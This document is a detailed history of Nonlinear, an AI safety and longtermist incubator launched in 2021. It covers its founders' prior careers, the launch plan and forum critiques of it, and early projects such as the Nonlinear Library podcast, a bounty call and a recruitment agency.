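# Nonlinear: the founding of an AI safety and longtermist incubator in 2021

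## The founders before 2021: viral media and charity incubation

Nonlinear is an organisation that looks for neglected ways of making advanced artificial intelligence safer and funds them or starts them itself. Its founders are Kat Woods, who had co-founded a charity incubator, and Emerson Spartz, who had built viral media companies. Woods announced it as the Nonlinear Fund on 18 March 2021 on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site of the effective altruism movement. *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (Woods, 2021) described a team of analysts who would find and vet promising projects, then make the best ones happen through grants, advocacy, public calls for proposals or new organisations of Nonlinear's own.

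Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. GiveWell, one of its best-known institutions, estimates how much good charities do per dollar and recommends a few "top charities". Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists focus especially on existential risks (x-risks), which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, because the loss would affect every later generation.

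AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, policy work and support for the people who do either. Some people use the term only for the technical research, which caused confusion in the comments under Woods's announcement. An incubator helps founders start new organisations, usually with an idea, training and first funding. Y Combinator, which backs young technology companies, is a familiar commercial example. Spartz calls Nonlinear an "x-risk incubator" in a profile on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

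### Emerson Spartz: from MuggleNet to Dose

In 1999 Spartz, then twelve and living in La Porte, Indiana, persuaded his parents to let him leave school and teach himself at home. He came across a free web-page maker, built sites about The Simpsons and golf, lost interest in both, then made MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site. Hardly anyone visited at first. He recalled in a podcast interview, Powderkeg's *Inside Innovation, Negotiation, and Virality with Emerson Spartz of Dose*, that he emailed every other Harry Potter webmaster he could find to exchange links, and that visitors began to arrive within a month. The first cheque, for about $6,000, came after roughly a year and a half. The team eventually grew to about 120 people, nearly all volunteers.

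In autumn 2006, as a 19-year-old student at the University of Notre Dame, he also co-wrote *MuggleNet.com's What Will Happen in Harry Potter 7*, a book of predictions about the last novel in the series. The predictions book spent six months on the New York Times children's bestseller list and sold about 350,000 copies.

Spartz graduated in 2009 and started Spartz Media the same year with Gaby Spartz. Their first sites included GivesMeHope, which collected anonymous uplifting anecdotes, and OMG Facts, launched in January 2010. By 2013, when investors put in $8 million, the company ran about thirty sites. It spent the money on software and on shifting towards a single site, Dose.com. In December 2015 it took the site's name and announced a second investment of $25 million, led by the broadcaster Tribune Media (Dose Media, *Dose, Formerly Spartz Media, Raises $25 Million Series B Financing*,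 2015). The total came to roughly $35 million. An interview with Spartz in Poynter (2016) placed all of it within "the past year", but the company received the first $8 million in 2013.

Dose produced little from scratch. A program called Keppler picked out stories with viral potential, and the company's editors chose among them. According to AdExchanger's *Tribune Media Invests $25M In Dose Media To Make Native Ads Viral*, editors then wrote the story up in a content management system called Dante, and Mendel optimised it. Poynter described algorithms that generated dozens of headlines for the same story and quickly measured which one worked best, presumably at this stage. Lovelace determined which platforms and social media feeds should carry the story first, and Darwin looked for the right audience across the web. Human judgement mattered most in selecting stories, but Spartz told Poynter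 that if his editors chose badly, the algorithms would correct for it based on traffic.

Dose also used its data to decide what to publish. Spartz had found that people share positive stories far more than negative ones, mainly because of what a shared story conveys about the person sharing it. Anger was the exception because, unlike sadness and anxiety, it rouses people to act. The company had stopped publishing pages built around a single photograph, because readers shared the photograph without the link. They shared lists and longer stories with the link, which brought visits that Dose could sell to advertisers. Until late 2015, all its revenue came from programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells ad space automatically. It planned to use Tribune's money to sell sponsored stories directly to brands and guarantee that they would spread.

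Estimates of the company's audience vary with the source and with what was counted. The journalist Mathew Ingram (2014) reported about 35 staff and more than 60 million page views a month in December 2014, about half of them on Dose.com. A year later the company claimed 50 million monthly visitors for Dose.com and OMG Facts, up from 12 million. However, AdExchanger cited a count of 17 million for the same two sites in October 2015, from the audience-measurement firm comScore. Poynter repeated the company's 50 million in January 2016 and put the staff at 50, about two-thirds of them engineers by AdExchanger's account. Spartz told the Powderkeg podcast that the company's content reached some 200 million people a month, while the podcast's host put visits to its sites at 50 million. Dose was a substantial business by any of these counts, but comScore's independent count was about a third of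 the figure that the company's founder and most profiles used.

Much of the sites' content had first appeared elsewhere, and this drew the sharpest criticism. Ingram wrote that Spartz's "somewhat cavalier attitude towards crediting the sources" seemed to shock many people in traditional media. The sites gave either no credit or a small "hat tip" link near the bottom of the page, which most of the journalists Ingram followed thought arguably unethical. In remarks Ingram quoted, Spartz openly compared the method to taking a virus already known to be potent, mutating it slightly and exposing new people to it. He added that original lists took longer to put together and that readers were no more likely to click on them.

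Spartz defended his sites to Poynter by arguing that old media offers what editors think people should want, while new media "gives people what they want". A local paper with no competitors could once decide what its town read, but nobody has that power any more. He also thought uplifting stories were better for readers than daily coverage of murders. These arguments answer the complaint that his sites were trivial, but not the complaint about credit, because an author still deserves a link when readers enjoy the story. Ingram observed that many readers do not care where a story comes from, but added that he was not calling this right. He accepted that a fine article that reaches nobody has in some sense failed, and that newsrooms ought to study how stories spread. Spartz acknowledged to Poynter that Dose's model could not fund investigative work such as a prize-winning series on the death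 penalty in Illinois, and said it was important for somebody to fund it.

Spartz probably left Dose in 2017, but no reliable report from the time confirms the date, and the record doesn't show when or how he came to effective altruism. The biography on his website covers Dose, more than twenty earlier viral sites and a television programme, *Morning Dose*, but doesn't mention effective altruism. The first firm date is March 2021, when he was investing in young companies and helping to run Nonlinear part time, according to the launch post, *Introducing the Nonlinear Fund*.

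### Kat Woods: from fundraising to incubation

Woods came from inside the movement. GiveWell's older records list her as Katherine Savoie. She built her earlier charities with Joey Savoie and other colleagues, so it is hard to attribute their results to any one person.

The earliest, Charity Science Outreach, raised money for other charities. A biography in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Comfort Languages and Nuanced Thinking (with Kat Woods)* (2020) credits it with nine "counterfactual dollars" for every dollar it spent, meaning dollars those charities would not otherwise have received. The ratio falls if the staff's sacrifices count as a cost. Wages were under $10,000 a person, and people who could have earned more elsewhere and donated part of it were in effect giving that money to Charity Science. In the comments on *Donate to keep Charity Science running*, an appeal for funds,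 one contributor calculated that including this cost would bring the ratio below two to one. The contributor thought this figure was also misleading, because the team had improved with practice and much of the money came late, from birthday and Christmas fundraisers. Charity Science's team acknowledged a range from fifty cents to eleven dollars per dollar spent, depending on the assumptions, which puts nine to one near the top.

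In 2016 the team scaled down its fundraising and looked for a charity to run directly. Four people spent six months comparing ideas for charities in global poverty and chose to send parents in India text message reminders of their children's vaccinations, one a week before each appointment and one the day before. Joey Savoie (2016) reported in *Charity Science Health receives GiveWell Experimental grant and other updates* that the new charity had filled its first budget with $200,000 through GiveWell and $50,000 from the EA community.

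Charity Science Health is the part of Woods's record that an outsider can best check, because GiveWell published its reasoning at each stage. The charity initially estimated that it could save a life for about $2,000. GiveWell's *Charity Science* (2016) gives a rougher, less optimistic estimate of $5,000 to $10,000, and a 15% chance that the project would produce a top charity by late 2019. A second grant, of $357,543, followed in July 2017. By then, GiveWell's model showed the programme to be about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell's *Charity Science Health* (2017) also reports high uncertainty about several of the model's inputs, including how much the messages would raise vaccination rates.

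The charity struggled to get parents' phone numbers cheaply. Only five hospitals agreed to enrol patients, so it turned to door-to-door surveyors, at a cost of 60 to 70 cents for each valid entry. In 2017 it had expected a total cost of 25 to 50 cents per participant. The randomised trial that GiveWell wanted was repeatedly delayed, and GiveWell ended its support in May 2019, before any trial had begun. GiveWell (2019) said that completing a trial would be expensive. It estimated the programme at about seven times the value of giving poor people cash, moderately below what it had recently been funding, and saw no standout operational success. It also noted that the founders, who had been part of the case for the earlier grants, had moved on to a new project. A final grant of $214,425 gave the charity time to look for other donors.

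In 2020 Charity Science Health merged with Suvita, a younger charity with the same aim, and in April 2023 GiveWell granted Suvita $3.3 million. GiveWell's *Suvita* (2024) rates that grant at 23 times the value of cash, assuming that text reminders raise vaccination rates by about two percentage points.

In a later biography of Woods, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that hosted one of her talks, claimed that Charity Science Health "helped vaccinate 200,000+ children". The team had earlier said that it had assisted over 200,000 families. Most of the children would have been vaccinated anyway. If the estimated two-point effect held for this group too, the reminders led to something like 4,000 additional vaccinated children, which is much less than the biography suggests but still a real achievement for a charity with a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

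The founders' new project, Charity Entrepreneurship, made the kind of search that had produced Charity Science Health an annual process. Under the plan in *Introducing Charity Entrepreneurship*, researchers would take one cause area a year and list the best charities to found in it. Would-be founders would then attend a two-month summer course, and the resulting charities would get a seed grant and weekly mentoring. The cause area would change each year because only so many people want to start a charity in any one field, and because the team might be wrong about which cause mattered most.

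The plan rested on an estimate of counterfactual impact. A founder needs three to eight years to build a charity that can run without them. In that time, an incubator that launches two or three charities a year would produce 6 to 24, and the post's writer did not believe that an experienced founder was 6 to 24 times better than the trainees. The argument holds only if the trainees would not have started equally good charities on their own. The only example given was Fortify Health, whose founders said they would probably not have started without the mentoring and initial funding.

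When asked for numbers, the organisation predicted that about ten people would attend each course and that half of the resulting charities would be good enough for a GiveWell incubation grant or the equivalent in animal welfare. For charities outside its list of researched ideas, it guessed that one in ten or one in twenty would meet that standard. A commenter thought 50% was high compared with commercial start-ups. The organisation replied that Charity Science Health and Fortify Health had both won GiveWell's support. These were only two cases, and GiveWell stopped supporting one of them in 2019.

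The incubator nonetheless became the most durable project Woods had helped to start. Savoie (2021) reported in *Presenting: 2021 incubated charities* that the third course, held that year, drew more than 2,000 applications and had 27 graduates. Suvita had come out of the first course. Ambitious Impact, which now runs the programme, says it has produced about 50 organisations, most of them launched after Woods started Nonlinear. In the round that begins in February 2027, founders will be given a problem and spend three funded months finding their own solution. In 2021 the incubator still chose the ideas first, and Woods promised in Nonlinear's launch post to use a similar research process for AI safety, including the "spreadsheet method" of comparing many options systematically.

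## The March 2021 launch plan and the questions it drew

*Introducing the Nonlinear Fund* set out a four-step plan. Analysts would find ideas, advisers would check them for hidden dangers, Nonlinear would turn the best into working projects, and those projects would lower the risk from advanced AI. Woods described the first three steps in some detail but said little about the last. A commenter called MichaelA wrote the steps out as a theory of change, an account of how an organisation expects its work to have its intended effect, and asked whether it was accurate.

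Woods called Nonlinear "means neutral", or willing to use whichever method suited the idea, but named grants and requests for proposals (RFPs) as its main tools. An RFP is a public offer to fund whoever presents the best plan for a stated task. The summary also listed advocacy and incubation as options, but the post didn't explain how Nonlinear would do either. Spartz's label of "x-risk incubator" therefore doesn't describe this first plan very well.

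### Comparing ideas in a spreadsheet

The research step followed the "spreadsheet method" that Woods brought from Charity Entrepreneurship. Analysts list as many ideas as they can in the rows of a spreadsheet. They then choose criteria, such as cost-effectiveness or indirect later effects ("flow-through effects"), and add them as columns. After researching how well each idea does on each criterion, they try to "destroy" the ideas by looking for contrary evidence or a single consideration serious enough to rule one out. Finally, they compare the remaining ideas and work out how to put them into practice.

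In an invented example, the analysts compare three ideas: a cash prize for anyone who finds and publishes a dangerous flaw in an AI system, a Spanish translation of an introductory AI safety course, and summer fellowships that bring economists into AI policy. They score each idea from 1 to 10 on three criteria, giving cost-effectiveness triple weight and ease of execution double weight.

| Invented idea | Cost-effectiveness (×3) | Ease of execution (×2) | Flow-through effects (×1) | Total |
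|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for published flaws | 9 | 8 | 7 | 50 |
| Translated course | 7 | 6 | 8 | 41 |
| Fellowships for economists | 5 | 8 | 6 | 37 |

The prize ranks well ahead until somebody points out that publishing the flaws would reveal them to people who want to misuse the systems. If the analysts can't find a safe way to run it, the prize is rejected and the translated course goes forward.

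The search for fatal objections has to be separate from the scoring, because a weighted total can hide one. Suppose the analysts had added safety as a fourth criterion, counted once, and given the prize 1 and the other two ideas 9. The prize would still have won, by 51 points to 50. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* presents this limit on any one factor's influence as an advantage, because in an ordinary cost-effectiveness calculation one huge number, such as the number of beings affected, can outweigh all the others. But the same limit also restricts how much a huge harm can lower an idea's score. Charity Entrepreneurship therefore used other methods as well, including the open-ended review described in its *Informed Consideration*, which leaves room for theoretical or subjective arguments that can decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

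Woods's earlier team had chosen Charity Science Health with a ten-step version of the method. According to *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*, the team spent one month of the six-month project on the criteria, then narrowed 30 options to eight, then five, then one. The team wished it had talked sooner to experts, who could have quickly eliminated weak options.

Researchers comparing health charities can look up randomised trials and costs, but few AI safety ideas had a comparable record in 2021, so most of the scores for them would have been judgements. Charity Entrepreneurship expected its model to be most useful where many factors matter and hard data are scarce. It also warned that scores can make judgements look like measurements, and generally gave the model only a quarter to a half of the weight in its conclusions. With a spreadsheet, analysts have to ask the same questions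 about every idea, but the quality of their answers still depends on how well they know the field.

### The advisers and the risk of doing harm

Woods wrote that there are many ways to make things worse by accident. She promised to spend hundreds of hours evaluating ideas and to have a panel of advisers vet the work, so as to spot dangers before a launch. It had five members:

- Jonas Vollmer, who headed EA Funds, a group of funds that distribute donors' money within the movement.
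- Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, on which Woods had been a guest.
- Alex Zhu, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA fund for reducing global catastrophic risks.
- Robert Miles, who explained AI safety on YouTube with grants from the same fund.
- David Moss, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement.

Nonlinear hoped to add people from all the major safety organisations and viewpoints. It didn't say in the launch post whether an adviser could block a project, or how many objections would be needed to do so.

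MichaelA welcomed the panel but asked about a danger that vetting each idea might not catch. An organisation that seemed "naive, slapdash, non-expert, or weird" could damage the reputations and relationships of other people working on AI safety and other existential risks. MichaelA said this was a question, not a veiled criticism, since every project carries some risk.

Woods replied that she literally lost sleep over the possibility of doing more harm than good. As evidence of her caution, she described a project she had considered launching in 2020. Many of the experts she asked liked the idea, but some had worries. Although their reasoning did not convince her, she dropped the project because she thought she should give weight to their greater experience in the area. She intended to treat Nonlinear's projects similarly, while accepting that no project would please everyone.

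MichaelA approved and offered a further reason for deferring, known as the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups can each take a harmful action alone, one group's mistake is enough to cause the harm. If five groups each independently have a one-in-ten chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. In a public question-and-answer session in December 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund: Ask Us Anything!*, a representative of the fund estimated that this kind of caution affected fewer than 10% of its grant decisions, though a larger share in areas such as policy and community building.

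Woods named neither the project nor the experts, so readers have to take her word for the story. If they do, it is good evidence of her attitude. It answers only part of the question, though, because dropping a project that worries experts prevents some harm, but an organisation can also look naive while running projects that nobody objects to.

### Paying for projects that do not yet exist

Once an idea had passed its checks, Nonlinear could give a grant to an organisation already working on it. The case for RFPs concerns ideas that have no such organisation. Woods asked readers to imagine a programme officer at a large foundation who has plenty of money and an exciting idea, but nobody is carrying it out, or the only team doing so is not very competent. The officer's job is too valuable to leave for a start-up. Persuading an existing organisation to take on the idea is socially difficult,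 and finding the right team is hard. Ordinary grantmaking doesn't help, because it chooses among projects that others have already started or proposed.

With an RFP, the funder describes the task first and teams respond. In the post's hypothetical case, Nonlinear offers up to $200,000 to the right team or teams for a particular idea. Applicants send a plan, evidence of their competence and a budget. The funder interviews the best of them, picks one, and then checks on its progress from once a month to once a year, which takes much less time than running the project itself. The offer also spreads the idea, because it shows that somebody is ready to pay for it. Nonlinear set no date for its first RFP.

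Woods slightly overstated the contrast with ordinary grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gave all but one of its November 2020 grants to individuals, and it often paid for one-off projects or a move into a new field, so new ideas could get money if somebody applied with them. But a funder that only waited for applications could not start with an idea of its own. RFPs solve that problem, provided that capable teams apply and the funder can recognise them.

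Woods was confident that "people will come." Requests for proposals (RFPs) were not new to AI safety in 2021, and an earlier one had drawn many applicants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, issued an RFP for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, counted about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. After expert review, the institute recommended 37 teams and planned to award them about $7 million, as Tegmark reported in *And the winners are…* (2015). Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, contributed $1,186,000. However, the institute set a broad goal under which academics could propose questions they already wanted to study, and it is harder to find someone to build an organisation around a funder's idea.

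The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported work to strengthen the effective altruism movement, reported far fewer applications than expected in the comments on *EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 forum post. The manager concluded that the field lacked mentoring and active outreach, and the fund hoped to try a request for proposals. A year later it was still receiving only about 12 applications a round.

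A much larger trial came in 2022, after Nonlinear's launch. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund published many examples of projects it wanted to see and invited anyone to apply. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reported more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, or 4%. The fund's staff had hoped that sympathetic founders from outside their circle, such as people in technology, would launch projects in its areas of interest, but few did. The call also took so much staff time that they thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent. It was not a pure RFP, since applicants could bring their own ideas, and proposals squarely within the fund's priorities were accepted at a much higher rate than 4%. Even so, the shortage of outside founders counts against Woods's optimism. An RFP relies on finding people who are ready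 to start, without the training that Charity Entrepreneurship gave its founders.

The funder must also be able to judge the applicants. *EA is vetting-constrained* described a start-up that reached the interview stage with one grantmaker, then learned that the grantmaker lacked the expertise to assess projects on existential risk and relied heavily on references. One commenter thought that the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts with good judgement, so hiring more staff at the funders would help less than people expected. Another disagreed, arguing that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely on factors such as the strength of the founding team. That comparison suits a recruitment service better than a research programme. It also overlooks that a bad AI safety project can set back other people's work, whereas a failed start-up mostly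 hurts its investors.

### Whether the founders knew enough

BrianTan raised this problem about Nonlinear itself in the most popular comment under the launch post, which scored 85 in readers' votes, compared with 71 for the post. BrianTan pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked why they expected to be able to compare ideas in the field. BrianTan also asked whether it would be better to hire a full-time researcher or find a co-founder with that background.

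Woods apologised for the miscommunication and said that Nonlinear would focus on non-technical work for now. She was studying machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, to communicate better with technical people, but was "very far" from being able to contribute to it. She planned to hire full-time researchers later, once she had outside feedback and a firmer strategy. Meanwhile, Nonlinear was putting together a second board, made up of machine-learning experts.

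Even with the work narrowed in this way, somebody choosing between two ways of supporting researchers still needs a view on which research matters and who does it well. Woods gave a better answer to another commenter, jackmalde, who suggested that established AI research organisations advise on what was worth doing and Nonlinear do the "grunt work" of making it happen. She said this was already part of the plan. One of Nonlinear's first steps would be to ask existing AI safety organisations what they wanted done and compile a full list, though it would make its own checks before launching anything. This would bring in expert knowledge at the start, when Woods's earlier team had wanted it.

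BrianTan was still unsure whether "non-technical" described Nonlinear's own research or the projects that the research would recommend. The only non-technical projects BrianTan could think of were work on AI strategy and policy, and campaigns about nearer-term dangers such as autonomous weapons. Woods gave the example of an organisation that would hire personal assistants and pair them with leading AI safety experts. She reasoned that the field was short of talent, and that making its best people more productive was one way to get more out of the talent it had.

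BrianTan liked the idea, and there was some evidence that it met a need. In the *Long-Term Future Fund* session three months earlier, a representative with long experience of hiring assistants said that more than half of them had taken up more time than they saved, and offered to fund anyone with a good proposal for finding better ones. The example made the plan much easier to picture, but it was the only one Woods gave in the thread, and it left unclear whether policy work would count.

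### What Nonlinear would add to existing funders

Another commenter, andyljones, asked what advantage Nonlinear would have over other organisations in the field, in particular the Long-Term Future Fund and Survival and Flourishing, two funders of work on the long-run future. The question was one of the highest-rated in the thread, with 40 points, and has no visible reply.

RFPs alone would not have been enough of an answer. MichaelA noted in the comments that the Long-Term Future Fund was already interested in more active grantmaking. A representative of the fund had said in December that it could post proposals it wanted people to work on, or approach people and encourage them to apply. The fund's managers were volunteers, so it was short of time rather than ideas. It was also giving out only about $500,000 a round, so a single offer of $200,000 would have used two-fifths of a typical round.

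Nonlinear could have made a reasonable case from these facts. It planned to have a team of analysts looking for neglected ideas, and it could easily have coordinated with the fund because Vollmer was on its panel. Its advantage would then have been staff time, and it would have kept that advantage only while the fund was short of staff time.

Woods posted seven replies between 18 and 21 March, including one about funding, which then came from a single donor. She had also invited readers to talk to her at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, so some people may have got answers in person. Nobody in the thread explained why the founders had chosen AI safety, how large or long the grants would be, or how the research process would differ from Charity Entrepreneurship's. Nor did anyone answer BrianTan's question about whether technical research might take two years or more to show results,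 or MichaelA's about "advocacy", which could have meant campaigning among the general public or just writing forum posts to interest other effective altruists.

The question of scope was more important than most of these, because it determined what expertise Nonlinear would need. MichaelA's list of possibilities ranged from paying doctoral students' tuition to funding start-ups that would try to build safe, human-level AI, and it included both technical research and work on existential risks other than AI. A funder could judge some of these with good references and common sense, but others would be hard even for a specialist to judge.

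MichaelA's question about the theory of change has no reply either. MichaelA asked whether Nonlinear expected to lower risk only through funded projects, or also directly through its published research. After finding that the organisation's website listed several aims and activities, MichaelA asked instead how much weight each would get, but added that the plan might already be explicit enough for a project at such an early stage.

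## The first projects and the turn to incubation

On 19 October 2021, Nonlinear released the Nonlinear Library, a podcast in which software read forum posts aloud. It was the first project that Nonlinear announced on the EA Forum after its launch. Over the following months, Nonlinear offered a bounty for ideas, advertised for someone to start a recruitment agency, and announced that it was becoming an incubator.

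### The Nonlinear Library

The Library took its material from the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. A program selected posts with at least 25 upvotes on the EA Forum or 30 on LessWrong. It included every post from the Alignment Forum because so few appeared there. The program converted the text to audio with a commercial speech synthesiser and published each recording as an episode in podcast apps.

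The speech was easy to produce. A commenter who had made a similar tool said the code for generating it was two lines long, and recognised the voice as Amazon's "Matthew", which Woods confirmed. Nonlinear's contribution was to select the posts, correct odd formatting and mispronunciations, and deliver the result without any effort from the listener. Woods had tried dozens of text-to-speech apps and found that they crashed, lost her place, or made her choose a new article every few minutes.

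An episode cost about $1, compared with at least $30 using a hired human reader. Nonlinear also thought that human readers would record perhaps seven articles a week, too few to keep up with new posts, let alone the archive. They would also need managing and replacing, whereas the software could mostly run on its own. Nonlinear called this "passive impact", by analogy with passive income, meaning good that continues with little work after an initial investment.

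The Library needed some upkeep. Listeners reported that the feed was missing many posts above the threshold, and that some episodes contained only the 22 seconds of introduction and sign-off. They most often asked for a link to the original post, which Woods said was difficult to add for obscure technical reasons.

Nonlinear used a hypothetical example to show the value of a larger audience. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report that is relevant to 1,000 effective altruists, and each of them who reads it produces $1,000 of good. The forum post gets 500 views and 100 people finish it, so the report produces $100,000 of good, or $1,000 per hour of research. One hour spent sharing links brings another 100 readers, which raises the total to $200,000 for 101 hours, or about $1,980 an hour. If 100 more people listen to an audio version, the total rises to $300,000, or about $2,970 an hour.

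The last two steps assume that everyone added is both new to the report and relevant to it. This assumption is weaker for listeners than for the original readers, because somebody who finishes a long report has usually chosen it, while a podcast feed plays whatever comes next. Some listeners would also have read the post anyway. Suppose that 40 of each additional 100 people would have read it regardless, and that it is relevant to only half of the other 60. Each step then adds $30,000 instead of $100,000, and the final figure is about $1,580 an hour, an increase of a bit more than 50% rather than a near tripling.

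The case for the Library still holds after this correction because each episode cost so little. Even if a relevant listener produced $1 of good instead of $1,000, the benefit from those 30 people would be thirty times the cost of the recording, whereas it would only equal the cost of a human narrator. This estimate leaves out the time Nonlinear spent setting up and repairing the system. Nonlinear also argued that a few pieces of research matter far more than the rest and that nobody can reliably pick them in advance. A service that spreads nearly everything will spread those few too.

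Some listeners said the Library helped them take in more material. One wrote after three months that it had replaced almost all their "more vapid listening" and got them through an extra 10 to 20 hours of material a week. Another commenter planned to stay with Google's phone assistant, which already read articles aloud. People who comment under a launch post are likely to be the keenest users, so these remarks are weak evidence about the average listener.

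The main objection was about permission. When a commenter asked whether Nonlinear got authors' consent, Woods replied that a bot converted posts automatically and that authors could fill in a form to opt out, either for one article or for everything. A commenter called Kirsten answered, "That is not how copyright works Kat!" Woods said that asking each person first "just wouldn't feasibly happen". She estimated that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled to reach more people and that fewer than 0.01% would object. Another commenter pointed out that 99.9% leaves 0.1%. Kirsten's misgivings also made the 0.01% estimate look implausible, since the forum had fewer than 10,000 authors.

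Commenters disagreed about whether the recordings were legal. One thought they might count as fair use, since forum posts earn nothing and nobody would lose money. Another replied that fair use would be hard to argue because Nonlinear was reproducing whole works without commenting on them. A more sympathetic commenter felt uneasy about having posts turned into a podcast, but would have welcomed a browser extension that read any page aloud, and saw the Library as early access to much the same thing.

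Woods was probably right that most authors would be pleased, but this doesn't show that asking them was unworkable. A commenter suggested that the bot could message each author and publish only after a yes. Someone else admitted they would accidentally fail to answer at least a fifth of such messages. Nonlinear would have lost those episodes and kept most of the rest. The opt-out also put the burden on people who might not know the Library existed. At launch, the system did not remove an episode when its author deleted the post. Woods added this to her list after a commenter raised it.

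Nonlinear stopped publishing new episodes of the Library on 26 September 2024, after releasing thousands. The forums now had official audio channels, and Nonlinear told listeners that further episodes would therefore have no counterfactual impact. This was a good reason by Nonlinear's own standard, and few organisations close a working product because someone else now offers it. The same reasoning implies that the Library made a difference for three years at most, unless its popularity encouraged the forums to start their own channels.

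### A bounty for bounties

Two weeks after the Library appeared, Spartz tried a cheaper way of finding ideas than a team of analysts. In *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty* (Spartz, 2021), he invited people to suggest bounties that would reduce existential risk. A bounty is a payment promised to anyone who delivers a stated result. It resembles an RFP, except that the funder pays after the work instead of choosing a team beforehand. Spartz said he would show the interesting suggestions to "smarter people with relevant expertise" and pay $1,000 for any idea that somebody funded.

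The suggestions in the comments varied in ambition. One person wanted to offer top mathematicians such as Terence Tao $5 million to spend a year on AI safety. Another commenter asked someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, about this. They replied that the field had no well-defined mathematical questions to give the mathematicians and that money alone probably wouldn't change what they worked on. A smaller proposal was to pay past applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund $100 to $500 to publish their applications so newcomers could learn from them. Others suggested rewards for finding errors in influential reports, or for the best article correcting a misconception about AI safety.

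One commenter preferred grants for most of these tasks, because a bounty may lead several people to do the same work when only one gets paid. This duplication matters little for finding errors but would be very wasteful for a year of research.

Spartz put the chance that at least one idea would get funding by the end of February 2022 at 80%, and his median forecast was two funded ideas. He never said in the thread whether any were funded or whether he paid anyone the $1,000. When a reader asked in March 2023 about testing a bounty platform, Spartz replied that Nonlinear had built one, called Superlinear, and had "paid out a few dozen bounties". The experiment therefore led to paid bounties, but Spartz didn't say in his reply what they were for or how useful the results were.

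### The hiring agency

On 17 January 2022 Nonlinear publicly sought a founder for the first time, to start an agency that Woods had given as an example in the launch thread. The agency would first recruit personal assistants for researchers and later recruit for other roles at longtermist organisations.

Nonlinear estimated that hiring one employee often takes more than 200 hours. The agency would write the advertisement, run the first interviews and test tasks, and pass on only the best candidates. Assistants were a good place to begin because the people who need them are often individuals who have never hired anyone, and because most want similar qualities, so a recruiter would improve with practice. Nonlinear had also checked for competitors and found that one service placed assistants only at a few academic institutions, another offered only remote assistants, and 80,000 Hours, a careers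 advice organisation, had stopped recruiting to focus on other work.

The call included a calculation that Nonlinear itself described as extremely oversimplified. If an assistant raises a researcher's output by 10%, then assistants for the ten best researchers add as much as one more top researcher. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 10% figure, and the Long-Term Future Fund's representative had lost time on most of the assistants they hired. If five of the ten assistants add 10% and the other five reduce their researchers' output by 5%, the gain falls from one researcher to a quarter of one. An agency that was good at telling the two groups apart would therefore be valuable, but its contribution would be only the difference between its choices and the ones the researchers would have made without it.

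In 2022 Nonlinear advertised for an executive assistant at $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Ten assistants at that rate would cost $600,000 to $1 million a year, which makes sense only if money is much easier to find than researchers.

The terms combined a request for proposals with the Charity Entrepreneurship model. Nonlinear chose the task. Applicants didn't need a plan or a budget, and could be anyone from a recent school leaver to an experienced recruiter. The founder would receive up to a year's salary, which Woods put at $30,000 to $150,000 when a commenter asked for a figure. Woods and Spartz would mentor the founder themselves, daily at first and then less often, for one to six months depending on the founder's experience.

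In April 2022 Woods announced that Nonlinear had found "three stellar people to incubate". By one co-founder's account, Nonlinear had first picked a fourth finalist, who then decided on another career. Woods approached the other three, warned them that the original funding might no longer be available, and encouraged them to try anyway. Nonlinear gave them a small amount of money to work together while they raised more, and outside funders later contributed. The three called their agency High Impact Recruitment.

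High Impact Recruitment offered to advertise jobs, screen candidates, headhunt for difficult roles and advise small organisations on their own hiring. Its first assignment was to find an assistant for Nonlinear, which did not end up hiring anyone. Lee McClenon, one of the agency's founders, reported dozens of conversations within a month about what effective altruist organisations needed. Another founder, Neil Ferro, handled a search for a chief operating officer at AI Safety Support, with applications due in August 2022.

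The three founders parted ways for other opportunities after several months, shortly before November 2022. McClenon became a leadership coach and still referred people looking for hiring help to Ferro. The original call still has the line "it exists now!" at the top, but in January 2026 a reader considering a similar service asked Woods what had gone wrong, since it looked as if "nothing stuck".

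The co-founder who described these events remembered Woods as an excellent coach and reviewer of grant applications, and said that the three had run the agency independently. They had expected more practical support, such as software and help with legal matters and fundraising. They also began without a contract, which the co-founder considered a basic requirement, although the lack of one caused no trouble. The co-founder liked Woods, so the criticisms are probably fair. Nonlinear had advertised up to a year's salary and close guidance. The three got the guidance but much less money, and had to raise their own funds almost from the start.

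### Money, talent and too few organisations

By early 2022 Nonlinear had a clearer answer to MichaelA's question about its theory of change. In the comments on *Some thoughts on recent effective altruism funding*, Woods announced that Nonlinear was launching a longtermist incubator. She gave two reasons, her experience at Charity Entrepreneurship and the lack of anyone else moving forward with the idea.

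In a description for donors written in April 2022 or later, Nonlinear said that tens of thousands of people were working full time to make AI powerful and only about a hundred to make it safe. It argued that longtermism had plenty of money and talented people but few charities to spend the money or employ the people, and that more founders would solve both problems. Nonlinear would research the best ideas, find people to carry them out, and connect them with mentors and funding. It aimed to launch dozens of charities and increase the number of talented people working on longtermism tenfold.

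This is easier to test than the plan of March 2021. If AI safety started with about a hundred people, a tenfold increase means about 900 new jobs, or 25 at each of three dozen charities. The new employees would also have to come from outside the field, because moving people between AI safety charities would not increase the total. None of Nonlinear's three example projects came close to that size. They were the Library, the hiring agency and EA Houses, which matched people who had spare rooms with people who needed somewhere to stay.

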